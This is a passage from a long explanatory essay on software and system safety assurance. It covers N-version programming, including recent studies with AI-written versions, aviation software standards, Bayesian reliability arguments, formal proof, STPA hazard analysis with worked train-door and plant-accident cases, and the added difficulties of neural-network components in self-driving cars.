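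One explanation, which Littlewood takes from work by Eckhardt and Lee, applies even if programmers make their mistakes separately. Suppose one input in 100 is difficult, and each program fails on a tenth of the difficult inputs and on no others. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, like the relief valves in the fault tree. Both programs fail together on a hundredth of the difficult inputs, or one input in 10,000. That is 100 times the one in a million we would get by multiplying their failure rates. When one program fails, the input was probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

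Voting still helps. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, single versions failed on average on 700 cases in a million, while groups of three failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on only about one case in a million.

AI models can now write many versions cheaply, so cost is no longer the main obstacle. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with programs from 23 AI models in three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases in a million, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake of using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from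 387 to 131. But more than half of the single-version failures came from one very bad program, which the other two members of a group could usually outvote. Without that program, the single-version average would have been about 173, so voting among the other programs gained much less.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar limit on a wider range of tasks. They tested programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

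Experiments of this kind can disprove independence, but they cannot establish it at the level that aircraft need. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If two actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

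Engineers still use separately written programs, often to detect errors rather than outvote them. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that control the slats and flaps on the wings of the Airbus A310. If the programs disagree for more than a short time, the system disconnects and the crew rely on backup procedures. On a Swedish railway, any disagreement turned the signals red. This design catches every error that only one program makes, but it can't detect errors the programs share.

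### How aircraft software is approved

Regulators approve airliner software without 340,000 years of testing because they also accept evidence about how developers built and checked it. The main guideline for such software in civil aviation is DO-178C, published in 2011 by RTCA, an American aviation standards organisation. It has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D. At Level A, for instance, testers must show that each condition in a decision in the code can change the outcome by itself. For a decision with 30 true-or-false conditions, this can take as few as 31 tests, while testing every combination would take about a billion.

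IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems, has four *safety integrity levels*, each corresponding to a range of failure rates. At the highest level, a system that operates continuously should fail dangerously no more than once in 100 million hours. But software developers normally justify a level by the techniques they used, such as stricter reviews and more thorough analysis, rather than by measuring a failure rate.

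Reviewers also examine the design. Bloomfield and Rushby divide this work into three tasks: checking that the specification captures the requirements, that the program does what the specification says, and that any code not traceable to a requirement, such as an unused function in a purchased library, can do no harm. Unlike a record of successful tests alone, these checks give engineers reasons to expect few faults.

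Good development practice is hard to translate into a failure probability. The committee that wrote DO-178B, the 1992 predecessor of DO-178C, looked for ways to estimate the probability of remaining software errors and found none it could trust, so the guideline contains no such figure. Littlewood objects that nobody has shown that following its procedures is enough to achieve a rate of one failure in a billion hours. There is little data on how reliable software developed by a given process is, and even good data would describe the average program, so the next one might be worse.

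Experts had to judge how reliable the shutdown software at Sizewell B was, because no formula could combine the different kinds of evidence. The software had about 100,000 lines of code. Before approval, the evidence included records of the development process, many tests and the largest automated code analysis of its kind at the time. However, the analysis could not handle some of the more complex code, and the tests did not represent real demands. The experts agreed that the evidence justified a figure of one failure in 1,000 demands, rather than the original target of one in 10,000. A reassessment of the rest of the plant showed that this was enough.

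Littlewood acknowledges that the safety record of airliners supports this kind of judgement, but equally competent engineers approved Ariane 5. The record also depends on pilots, maintenance and accident investigation, so it cannot show how much the software rules contribute. Those rules start from the aircraft's requirements, so following them would not have exposed Boeing's mistaken assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS.

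### Combining prior confidence with modest testing

*Bayesian inference* combines such judgements with test results by treating confidence as a probability and revising it as evidence arrives. Normally the assessor has to give a probability for every possible failure rate before testing starts, but no one knows enough to do that. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only one or two beliefs, such as 80% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 (an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020). The assessor then calculates the worst result consistent with those beliefs. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive such worst cases for the chance that software will run without failure in future.

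In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a careful examination of the design has made engineers 95% confident that a program has no faults. If it then runs for n hours without failing, they can expect another 10n hours without failure. The reasoning is easy to check. Let x be the chance that the program, if it does have faults, would still get through the first n hours. At a constant failure rate, its chance of getting through all 11n hours is x¹¹. So after a clean test of n hours, the chance of another 10n clean hours is

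(0.95 + 0.05x¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05x),

which is at least 96% whatever the value of x. Without the prior confidence, the reasoning that gave even odds for another n hours gives only one chance in 11 for another 10n.

Most of that 96% comes from the engineers' judgement before the test. If they are 95% confident that the program has no faults, they must already give it at least a 95% chance of running for any period without failure. The conclusion is therefore only as good as that judgement. If they should have been only 60% confident, the same test supports a much lower figure.

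*Bootstrapping* reduces the initial testing further by spreading the claim over time. An aircraft type may eventually fly for a billion hours, but only a few aircraft fly in the first year. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that confidence in 100,000 hours is enough for that year. With the tenfold multiplier, this takes 10,000 hours of testing, or about six weeks on ten test rigs. If the first year passes without a failure, its flying hours support a claim about a larger fleet in the second year, and so on. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) develops this approach using the example of self-driving vehicles. Their software is updated often, and each update in principle restarts the count of failure-free operation. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*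 (2026), later methods carry evidence over from the old version by assuming, among other things, that the new version is an improvement. That assumption would have been false for the update that eventually disabled Mars Global Surveyor.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, objects that bootstrapping exposes other road users to undue risk, because the public takes part in the experiment before the evidence has been gathered. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that Koopman accepts the method when it starts from justified prior confidence. They concede that early users face a higher estimated risk per hour than later ones, but consider this ethical as long as the risk is tolerable at every stage. They add that airlines report incidents, investigators look for the causes, and regulators can order corrections or ground a fleet, as they did with the 737 MAX.

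In the summary of his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), Koopman also rejects arguments that start from a program being "probably perfect", which is close to the 95% in the example. He would rather base confidence on the safety case, the argued explanation of why the vehicle is safe, than on miles driven. How much this matters in practice depends on the evidence for the 95%. For conventional flight software, that evidence is decades of similar projects and engineers who can read the code. A new kind of system has no such history, and a first year on the road without accidents cannot make up for it.

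### What formal proof adds

Engineers can sometimes use *formal verification* to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input, not only the inputs tested. Tests of the air tank's computer missed the jump from 255 to 0 in its pressure count. If the programmers had tried to prove that the compressor stays off at every pressure above 8 bar, the proof would have failed at that jump and they would have seen why.

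A proof covers only the properties stated in it. A prover would confirm that the tank's program meets its specification, even though that specification lets the compressor keep running because of a loose gauge wire. Proofs also depend on assumptions about the processor and other equipment, and the people or tools that produce the proofs can make mistakes. Littlewood adds that a wrong proof gives no information about how often the program will fail.

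For a long time, the other obstacle to proof was the work it required. Tony Hoare conceded in 1996 that he and his colleagues had been wrong to expect programmers to welcome proof as programs grew larger and more critical. He said that critical programs had outgrown the available methods, and that the world did not suffer much from the kind of error those methods were meant to prevent. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, which took roughly 20 person-years.

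AI models are now reducing the work of writing proofs. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) gave models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that a computer could check. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and on 27% in Lean, a general proof language. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Engineers do not have to trust the model, because a separate program checks every step of the proof. These tasks were much smaller than a flight-control system, so they do not establish how much work a proof for an airliner would now take, but the effort per proved line of code is clearly falling from the level of seL4. As proofs take less work, writing the specification becomes a larger share of the remaining effort.

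## How do STAMP and STPA anticipate hazards, and do they find more than older methods?

Before anyone can prove that a program meets its specification, someone has to decide what the specification should forbid. Nancy Leveson's STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which dates from the early 2000s, offers a way to decide. FMEA and fault trees mostly attribute accidents to component failures, while STAMP attributes them to a failure to keep the system within safe limits, whether or not a component broke. Leveson and her colleagues at MIT have built several tools on this model, including STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) for finding hazards in a design and CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) for analyzing past accidents.

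### Safety as a control problem

The basic unit of STAMP is the control loop. For the air tank, the small computer is the *controller*, and the tank with its compressor is the *controlled process*. The computer's commands to start and stop the compressor are *control actions*, and the gauge readings returned to it are *feedback*. The controller uses the feedback to update its *process model*, which is its estimate of the tank's current state, such as a stored pressure of 6.2 bar. An algorithm then uses that model to choose the next command. Human controllers also have process models, but they choose their actions using training and judgement.

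*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) lists four requirements for such loops, taken from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a means of affecting the process, a model of it and a way to observe it. In the tank with the loose gauge wire, the computer cannot observe the pressure, so its process model is wrong. The pressure climbs even though the computer follows a sensible rule and the compressor responds to its commands.

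Leveson argues that accidents involving software or people usually happen when the controller's process model differs from the real state. When an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in 1993, its pilots could not switch on reverse thrust because the software blocks it in the air. The aircraft was skimming over water on the runway, and for this and other reasons the software still registered it as flying. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill. In another of Leveson's cases, the people had the wrong model. As part of a planned test, a navy pilot who was ferrying missiles aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile. Nobody involved knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead.

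STAMP treats safety as a set of *constraints* on the system's behaviour, which the control loops have to enforce. The tank's constraint is that the pressure must never exceed 12 bar. A stuck valve can cause a violation, so STAMP still covers component failures, but so can a wrong requirement, a late reading or two controllers that give conflicting commands.

Control loops also form levels. An operator sets the limits in the tank's computer and watches its display. A manager decides how often a crew inspects the valves, and learns their condition from maintenance reports. Regulators issue rules to the company and receive its accident reports, and a legislature is the level above the regulators. Leveson draws one such hierarchy for developing a system and another for operating it. For each human controller, she also records the person's responsibilities, authority and accountability. A manager's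 process model can be wrong in the same way as a computer's. If the last inspection report is two years old, the manager may cut maintenance on a plant that has since deteriorated.

Leveson counts law, insurance, workplace culture and self-interest as forms of control. This definition is so broad that an investigator can describe almost any accident afterwards as a lapse of control. The harder test of STAMP is whether it helps engineers find hazards in advance, which is the purpose of STPA.

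### STPA on a train door

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the standard guide to the method, sets out four steps. A simplified version of the automatic train door example in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) shows how the steps fit together.

The analysts first name the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. Doors that are open while the train is moving or away from a platform could let passengers fall out, doors that close on a person could crush them, and doors that stay shut when people have to get out could trap them in a fire.

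Next, the engineers draw the control structure. A door controller, a small computer, sends "open" and "close" commands to the door motors. The doors send back their position and a signal if something is caught between them. The controller also receives the train's speed, a signal that the train is lined up with a platform, and an evacuation alarm. Above the controller is the driver, and above the driver is the railway company with its rules and training. The drawing leaves out wiring and circuit boards, so engineers can make it before designing either.

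In the third step, the analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. STPA gives them four possibilities to consider for each command, so two commands produce at least eight *unsafe control actions*.

| How the command is unsafe | "Open" | "Close" |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The doors stay shut when passengers have to evacuate | The doors stay open as the train leaves |
| Given when it should not be | The doors open while the train is moving | The doors close on someone in the doorway |
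| Too early, too late or out of order | The doors open just before the train stops | The doors close only after the train has started |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The motor stops with the doors half open during an evacuation | The motor keeps pushing after the door has met an arm |

The categories overlap, since opening the doors just before the train stops is both opening them too early and opening them while the train is moving. This is not a problem as long as each dangerous action appears in at least one category.

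None of these commands is unsafe in itself. The presentation *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* divides an entry into four parts: the controller, whether it gives or withholds the command, the command, and the context. The context takes the most work to specify. For example, three conditions for the "open" command are whether the train is moving, whether it is lined up with a platform, and whether people have to evacuate. These combine in eight ways. Opening the doors is hazardous in five of them: the four in which the train is moving, and the one in which it has stopped away from a platform and nobody has to evacuate. In two others, the train has stopped and people have to evacuate, so keeping the doors shut is hazardous. The last is a routine stop at a platform, where keeping the doors shut would inconvenience passengers but not endanger them.

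A fire on a moving train is the difficult case, because passengers may choke if the doors stay shut and fall if they open. The door controller cannot solve this, since the train has to stop first, so analysing the doors leads to a requirement for the brakes or the driver.

The fourth step is to find *loss scenarios*, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why a safe one might have no effect. Falzone and Treynor Sloss sort them into four groups. The controller may behave wrongly, for example if its programmers allowed the doors to open below 5 km/h to save time at stations. Its feedback may be wrong or missing. A correct command may never arrive, perhaps because fire has burnt through the cable. Or the command may arrive but fail to move the doors, for instance because ice has jammed them.

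As an example of wrong feedback, suppose the controller calculates the train's speed from the rotation of a wheel. A train braking on wet leaves can lock its wheels and slide. The sensor correctly reports that the wheel is not turning, so the controller's process model shows the train as stationary, and the controller opens the doors at 30 km/h. The sensor, the program and the motors have all met their specifications, so an engineer who asked how each part could fail might miss this case.

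The analysts can now write requirements such as these:

- The door controller must not command the doors to open unless the train is stationary, and must determine this correctly even when the wheels have locked.
- When the train is stationary and the evacuation alarm is active, the door controller must command the doors to open, wherever the train has stopped.

The first requirement leaves designers free to use radar, a sensor on an unbraked axle or something else. The second corrects the simpler, plausible rule of never opening the doors away from a platform, because that rule would trap passengers if the train stopped in a tunnel with a fire on board. Leveson considers it a major advantage that engineers can write such requirements at the start of a project. The older methods need a fairly detailed design, and by the time one exists, changing a requirement can be expensive enough to make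 the project fail.

Analyses of real railways have found similar scenarios. A 2025 thesis by Wataru Suzuki uses STPA to analyze plans for semi-automatic driving on the Tokaido Shinkansen, a Japanese high-speed line. In one of his scenarios, a passenger is standing undetected between the train doors and the platform doors at departure, which can happen without any component failing.

### The explosion at Shell Moerdijk

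In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Leveson reanalysed the accident with CAST, using the Dutch Safety Board's investigation. Operators had shut the plant down briefly to replace the catalyst pellets in the reactor. To restart the plant, they warmed the reactor with ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid. The ethylbenzene reacted with the new pellets, which released gas and raised the pressure. Liquid in a neighbouring vessel then rose above its maximum level. An automatic protection system closed the outlet to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas. The operators went on heating, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices. The blast and burning pellets hit two people working opposite the unit.

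According to Leveson, every protective device worked as designed until the vessels burst. The designers of the device that closed the outlet had not considered that the plant might need to keep liquid out of the flare and let gas into it at the same time.

The operators' decisions seem understandable given what they knew. They expected alarms and pressure swings during a restart, and they thought the reactor was warming too slowly. Their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising, and the reactor had too few sensors to detect its hot spots. The control software, configured for normal production, gave them almost no help during a restart and did not stop the process when temperature and pressure became unsafe. Their written instructions left out the flow of nitrogen, which both the operators and the designers thought unimportant. Operators without the necessary experience had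 written those instructions, and no safety expert had reviewed them.

Everyone also believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this to be true, but the composition of the catalyst changed over the years and nobody repeated them. Similar incidents had occurred at other Shell plants, where special conditions prevented an explosion, but the news either did not reach the people at Moerdijk or did not change their minds. Shell had procedures for reviewing changes but did not follow them effectively. The Dutch regulators, short of resources, mainly checked that the company had the right documents and made a few spot checks on whether it used them.

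Leveson sorts the causes of accidents into three levels: the events, the conditions that directly produced them, and the reasons those conditions existed. A better outlet valve would prevent one kind of explosion at one kind of plant, while retesting assumptions after every change protects a company against many others.

This explains the accident better than a list of operator errors does, but it is less convincing as evidence that STPA would have prevented the explosion. An STPA team at Moerdijk would have relied on the same chemists and the same old test results, and might well have written down that a runaway reaction was impossible. Recording the design's assumptions, as Leveson recommends, could have ensured that any change in the catalyst triggered a new test. That would probably have worked, but so would Shell's own procedures for managing change if people had followed them.

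### The comparison at a fertiliser plant

In 2022, Faisal Jamal, Kamran Arif, Arooba Arooj and John Thomas presented a test of STPA against HAZOP that Leveson calls the most scientific comparison of the two methods. It examined a fertiliser plant's system for removing carbon dioxide, which had both automatic and human controls. Before the plant went into operation, an experienced HAZOP team, led by facilitators with decades of practice, had examined the system and produced 436 actions. Independent reviewers checked the results for gaps.

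The plant had a hydrogen fire after it started up. One contributing cause was a missing requirement to cut off a supply of seal gas when another unit, the methanator, shut down. None of the 436 actions covered this. A separate team then applied STPA to the same system, using only the information available before start-up and without knowing about the fire. The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, took less than half the time and knew the plant less well. It identified the causes of the fire and the corrections that the plant adopted afterwards.

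Both methods found physical problems such as blocked valves. HAZOP did less well than STPA at finding missing or unsafe logic in the automation, absent feedback, and conflicts between an automatic action and a human command. For example, it missed cases where an automatic shutdown works in every situation but one, and an operator could easily overlook the exception. STPA may do better here because, as in the train door example, analysts apply its four possibilities to commands and then ask what information the controller needs to choose the right one. HAZOP's guide words concern conditions such as flow and pressure.

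The blinding makes this stronger evidence than the usual success story, in which analysts apply a favoured method to an accident they already know about. But the study covers only one system, and the HAZOP had already missed the cause of a real fire there, so STPA could only match or beat HAZOP at finding that cause. A fair comparison would use many plants and include accidents that an earlier STPA had missed. The STPA team could also ask questions about the system. The answers drew only on material from before start-up, but if the people answering knew about the fire, they could still have revealed which questions mattered. The study is also not independent of the method's developers, since Thomas wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson.

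### Other comparisons

In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, Leveson says that hundreds of evaluations have all favoured STPA, and that every one that measured effort found STPA took orders of magnitude less effort. She is more cautious about HAZOP in her 2026 article on loss prevention, writing that very few scientific comparisons exist and that the two methods' costs still need comparing. The fertiliser study does not support a difference of orders of magnitude either, since STPA took less than half the time, which is a good saving but far short of a factor of ten.

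Some results are less favourable to STPA. In 2015 Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner of the University of Stuttgart ran a controlled experiment in which 21 students applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to three systems, one of them a train door. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements, but it took inexperienced analysts longer. In 2019 Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a car's collision-avoidance system and found that the two gave similar results, though FMEA identified more hazards from component failures and STPA more from software errors. This difference fits what each method is designed to find, and it is a reason to use both.

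Leveson fairly complains that published comparisons often match HAZOP experts with people who have just learned STPA, and that the systems studied are often very simple. Both problems would hide an advantage that shows up mainly in complicated systems. The lack of STPA experts also means that most published comparisons, including those that favour STPA, provide little evidence of how well it works when experts use it.

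Regulators have tried STPA themselves. In a 2021 project, staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned the method and used it to find real flaws in control systems that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. In a project reported in 2024, specialists from American, European and Brazilian aviation authorities, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA applied STPA to real systems, compared it with current practice, and identified benefits and limitations for both regulators and industry. These projects show that people outside MIT can learn the method and benefit from it, although Thomas co-wrote both reports. The nuclear staff described STPA as a complement to their existing work, which is more modest than Leveson's view that the old approach needs replacing as a foundation.

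### Google's experience

Evidence comes from Google, which did not invent STPA and uses it on systems made almost entirely of software. Google began training engineers in the method in 2021, with a class of 40. Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe an outage from the same year in a magazine of the computing association USENIX.

Google gives each internal service a quota of computing resources. A program called the rightsizer lowers the quota when a service consistently uses less. In 2021 the rightsizer received a usage figure for a critical service that was far below its real use, and calculated a new quota to match. The system held the change for several weeks so that someone could stop it, but it never notified anyone. The quota then fell and a significant outage followed. In STPA's terms, the system had been in a hazardous state for weeks, and a message to an engineer could have ended that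 state.

Engineers had worked hard on the formula for adjusting quotas and much less on the calculation of current use that fed into it. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that Google often found the same problem as it analysed more systems, with feedback less well understood than commands. To fix the rightsizer, engineers redesigned other parts of the system that had seemed unrelated, rather than taking the usual approach of setting a stricter reliability target for the program.

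Part of STPA's benefit comes from drawing the control structure. Software engineers usually work with data-flow diagrams, which at Google can have more than 100 boxes. A typical control structure there has 10 to 15, according to Holthaus in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*. One with only four boxes immediately showed that a controller was not receiving information it needed for its decisions.

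Each analysis took weeks of engineering time. Together the analyses found hundreds of scenarios, and engineers fixed many of them with quick patches or planned redesigns. This is encouraging, but nobody knows how many of the scenarios would have caused an outage, or how many an ordinary design review would have found with the same effort. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say the dangerous scenario in the rightsizer's case "quickly jumped out", but they wrote after the outage, when it was easier to see.

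Holthaus describes several difficulties in spreading the method at Google. Engineers found the loss of the Mars Polar Lander interesting but did not see how it applied to their own software, so the trainers had to develop examples from Google. It was also hard to teach engineers in a two-day workshop how much detail to put into a control structure. A three-day workshop covering all four steps filled up within days, but only about half of those registered came, and most who attended did not go on to try STPA on their own systems. STPA will reach fewer systems if it depends on a few experts than if any team can apply it after a short course. Google has continued teaching it, and *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026) offered a half-day course to engineers from other companies in March 2026.

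### Why the list of hazards is never complete

Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that there are only four types of unsafe control action. This is roughly true as a matter of logic, since a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But an analyst who checks all four for every command may still miss hazards.

This method gets harder to apply as the analyst adds conditions, because each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of contexts. The train door had three conditions and eight contexts, and four more conditions, such as whether another train is passing, would make 128. The same doubling makes exhaustive testing impractical. STPA works better than testing here because an analyst can dismiss whole groups of contexts at once, such as every one in which the train is moving. But the analyst has to choose the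 conditions and may miss some. The team will list the locked wheels, for example, only if someone knows that trains slide on leaves. Analysts will also miss a controller's commands if they leave the controller out of the control structure.

Finding loss scenarios is the STPA step that depends most on the analyst's imagination, and beginners may get stuck on it. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, similar to the one for unsafe control actions, to guide beginners and help reviewers look for gaps. This should make results depend less on who does the analysis, but it cannot supply a fact that the whole team lacks, such as the reaction between ethylbenzene and the new catalyst.

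Leveson does not promise certainty. Surfing Complexity's *Safe by design?* (2020), a software practitioner's notes on one of her workshops, covers her talk on safety assurance under the heading "All we can do is find problems". The notes also contrast her views with those of resilience engineers, who study how people keep complicated systems working and think people will inevitably have to adapt to situations the designers did not foresee. Leveson thinks it is dangerous to depend on people adapting, and that designers who do so have not done their job.

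The Moerdijk accident supports Leveson's view, because managers relied on operators to notice something strange and stop the process without giving them the training or displays to do it. The 737 MAX case gives some support to both sides, since one crew coped with the faulty sensor and the next did not. If no hazard analysis is complete, people will always have to adapt sometimes, and it is sensible to prepare them for that without relying on it to control any hazard the analysis has found.

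### The dispute over probabilities

STPA does not estimate how often anything will happen, which defenders of probabilistic risk assessment consider a serious gap. Without probabilities, engineers with hundreds of scenarios and a limited budget have no obvious way to decide which to address first. Probabilities can also show that a popular measure is nearly worthless, as with the third relief valve on the air tank. And a regulator deciding whether a reactor or an airliner is safe enough needs a figure to compare with a limit.

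The number of unsafe control actions is a poor guide to which design would injure fewer people. In 2016 Thomas and Megan France applied STPA to four designs for automated parking and found 50% more unsafe control actions to prevent in the highly automated ones, but greater automation had also made some driver errors less harmful.

The best argument for probabilistic assessment is that it has sometimes drawn attention to the right hazards. In 1975 a large American study of reactor safety, led by Norman Rasmussen, concluded that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than the sudden break of a large pipe, on which designers had concentrated. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island combined a small leak with human error. However, the study ranked dangers more reliably than it estimated their size. Reviewers found in 1978 that it greatly understated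 the uncertainty in its numbers.

Leveson replies that modern systems violate the method's assumptions. She says it requires component failures to be independent and does not work for design errors, software, new technology or human mistakes in complex systems. STAMP therefore defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints. A 2021 MIT thesis by Dro Gregorian and Sam Yoo uses this definition to rank STPA's findings, replacing the likelihood of a scenario with the effectiveness of the measures against it.

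Her point about independence is overstated. Analysts have long included common causes in their calculations, as β does for the two relief valves, although the estimate is only as good as the records behind it. Her argument is stronger for design errors. There are no records of how often engineers forget that a train can slide with its wheels locked, and once somebody has thought of it, the useful response is to change the design. But her alternative also depends on judgement, and two experts may disagree about a control's effectiveness as widely as about a probability. It also gives a regulator no figure to compare with a limit.

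The two approaches can be used together. STPA can reveal that locked wheels might let the doors of a moving train open, a scenario that may never have appeared in a fault tree. A railway with records of wheel slides can then estimate how often a slide would coincide with a command to open the doors, and decide whether to fit a second speed sensor before running the trains again or wait until the next overhaul.

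## What changes when a component learns its behaviour from data?

A train's door controller opens the doors according to rules a programmer wrote. If a rule is wrong, an engineer can find the line of code, see why it fails when the wheels lock, and change it. Suppose the railway also trains a neural network to detect, from camera images, anyone standing too close to the doors. Hazard analysis, testing and proof all become harder, because each relies on something the network does not provide.

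### Requirements without a specification

To check a program against the requirement "the network must report every person within half a metre of the doors", someone has to restate it in terms of the camera's output, a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. Nobody knows how to define a person that way. Everyday words are also imprecise, so the developers of a self-driving car have to decide whether "pedestrian" includes a man on a skateboard, a cyclist who has got off to push, or a reflection in a shop window.

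Developers of a learned component supply examples, such as labelled photographs, and the labels take the place of a specification. Philip Koopman's slides *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) list the difficulty of validating such data among the main obstacles to using traditional software safety methods. Bloomfield and Rushby add that training takes so many examples that another AI system often labels them, so engineers cannot assume that the labels are good.

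Training examples can also omit cases without anyone deciding to exclude them. Koopman's article in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain and no construction zones. No requirement excluded people in yellow raincoats, and reviewers had no document in which they could have noticed the omission.

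When a neural network learns its behaviour from data without a specification, reviewers cannot check that the requirements were specified correctly or that the network does what was specified. To rule out harm from parts of the network that no requirement calls for, they would have to trace its millions of weights to requirements, but no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

### Opaque designs

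Fault trees and FMEA depend on dividing a system into parts with known jobs. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) explains why this fails for controllers trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high score. A conventional drone has separate modules for perception, path planning and motor control, and engineers can verify each one. A trained controller may use a single network to turn sensor readings into motor commands, which leaves no separate modules to examine.

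STPA works better at first, since an analyst can draw the network as a single box and ask which of its commands would be unsafe. The difficulty comes in the fourth step, when the analyst must work out why the controller might give such a command. For the train door, the cause was a process model that showed a sliding train as stationary. In a network, the process model and the rule for choosing commands are mixed in the same weights. Senczyszyn and colleagues can find statistical links between conditions and unsafe behaviour, but they cannot fully interpret the decisions.

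### Similar inputs, different outputs

Engineers trust a relief valve at pressures between those they have tested because its behaviour rarely changes abruptly. Neural networks often behave smoothly too, which is why they work on new photographs, but their output can also change abruptly where no one would think to test. In a 2013 study that Koopman cites, changes too faint for a person to see made networks stop recognising a car and a bus. Researchers have since made small stickers that cause networks to misclassify traffic signs, and patterns that cause a given network to misclassify almost any picture.

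An attacker has to construct such patterns, so they are weak evidence about ordinary driving. Koopman's examples of ordinary failures are more worrying for safety. Slight blur or haze can degrade detection considerably, and a system that normally detects people may miss one standing next to a light pole. Testers cannot rely on a few cases from each group to find such failures, because they do not know which cases a network will handle alike.

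### Corrections with distant effects

When developers find that a network misses people beside light poles, they usually add examples of such scenes and train it again. Training adjusts weights that the network also uses for every other picture, so the correction can change how it handles any of them. Changing an ordinary program carries a similar risk, but engineers can separate its modules and trace which ones use the altered code.

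The correction may also fail. In Austin, Texas, the school district told Education Week (2026) that Waymo's driverless taxis kept illegally passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent it. Koopman suspects that such failures come from *end-to-end learning*, where one network handles most of the task from camera to steering. This produces sophisticated driving with less initial engineering, but it may be hard to work out which new training examples would remove an unwanted behaviour. He presents this as speculation, and nobody outside the company can easily test it.

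### Conditions that differ from the training data

A learned component can be accurate on its test photographs but unreliable in service because conditions have changed, a problem engineers call *distribution shift*. Koopman gives the example of a car trained on data from dry days and wet days. A road that is damp after rain falls between the two groups, and the network might treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen or flooded road is far outside both groups, so the data give no basis for any response, but the network still produces one, often with a high confidence score.

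More data would help with damp roads, but it helps less with events that are part of normal driving yet too rare to appear in the sample. Koopman compares these events to lottery prizes. Records of a million Powerball tickets would probably include a $50,000 prize but no jackpot.

Familiar things can also combine in unfamiliar ways. If a person is holding the pole of a stop sign that is fixed in the ground, a driver should stop, wait for the person to cross, and go. If the pole is not fixed, the person is probably a construction worker, and the driver should wait until the worker turns the sign. A network may be trained on thousands of examples of people, poles and stop signs without learning that this difference matters. Koopman therefore uses "edge case" to mean anything under-represented in the training data, even if it is common on the road.

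### The heavy-tail argument

Developers of self-driving cars have mostly improved them by driving them and correcting the failures they find. Whether this can make a car safe enough depends on how many different kinds of surprise occur on the road. Koopman compares two imaginary worlds in which a new car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles and correct everything they find.

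| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises at the start | 1 million | 1 million |
| Miles between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds that appear during testing | Practically all | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the corrections | About 22 billion | 1.01 million |

The last row follows from the formula for failure-free tests. In the first world, each kind should turn up about ten times during testing, so the chance that it never does is exp(−10), or 1 in 22,000. The corrections therefore make surprises 22,000 times rarer. In the second world, that chance is exp(−0.01), or 99%, so a billion miles of testing and the corrections that follow make surprises only 1% rarer. Statisticians say that such a world has a *heavy tail*, meaning that each rare event adds a negligible amount of risk, but together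 they make up much of the total.

Developers can get an early hint of which world they are in by checking whether surprises repeat. After 20 surprises, the chance that at least two are of the same kind is 87% in the first world and 0.2% in the second. Developers still have to judge what counts as the same kind, for example whether a child in a yellow raincoat and a worker in a yellow vest do.

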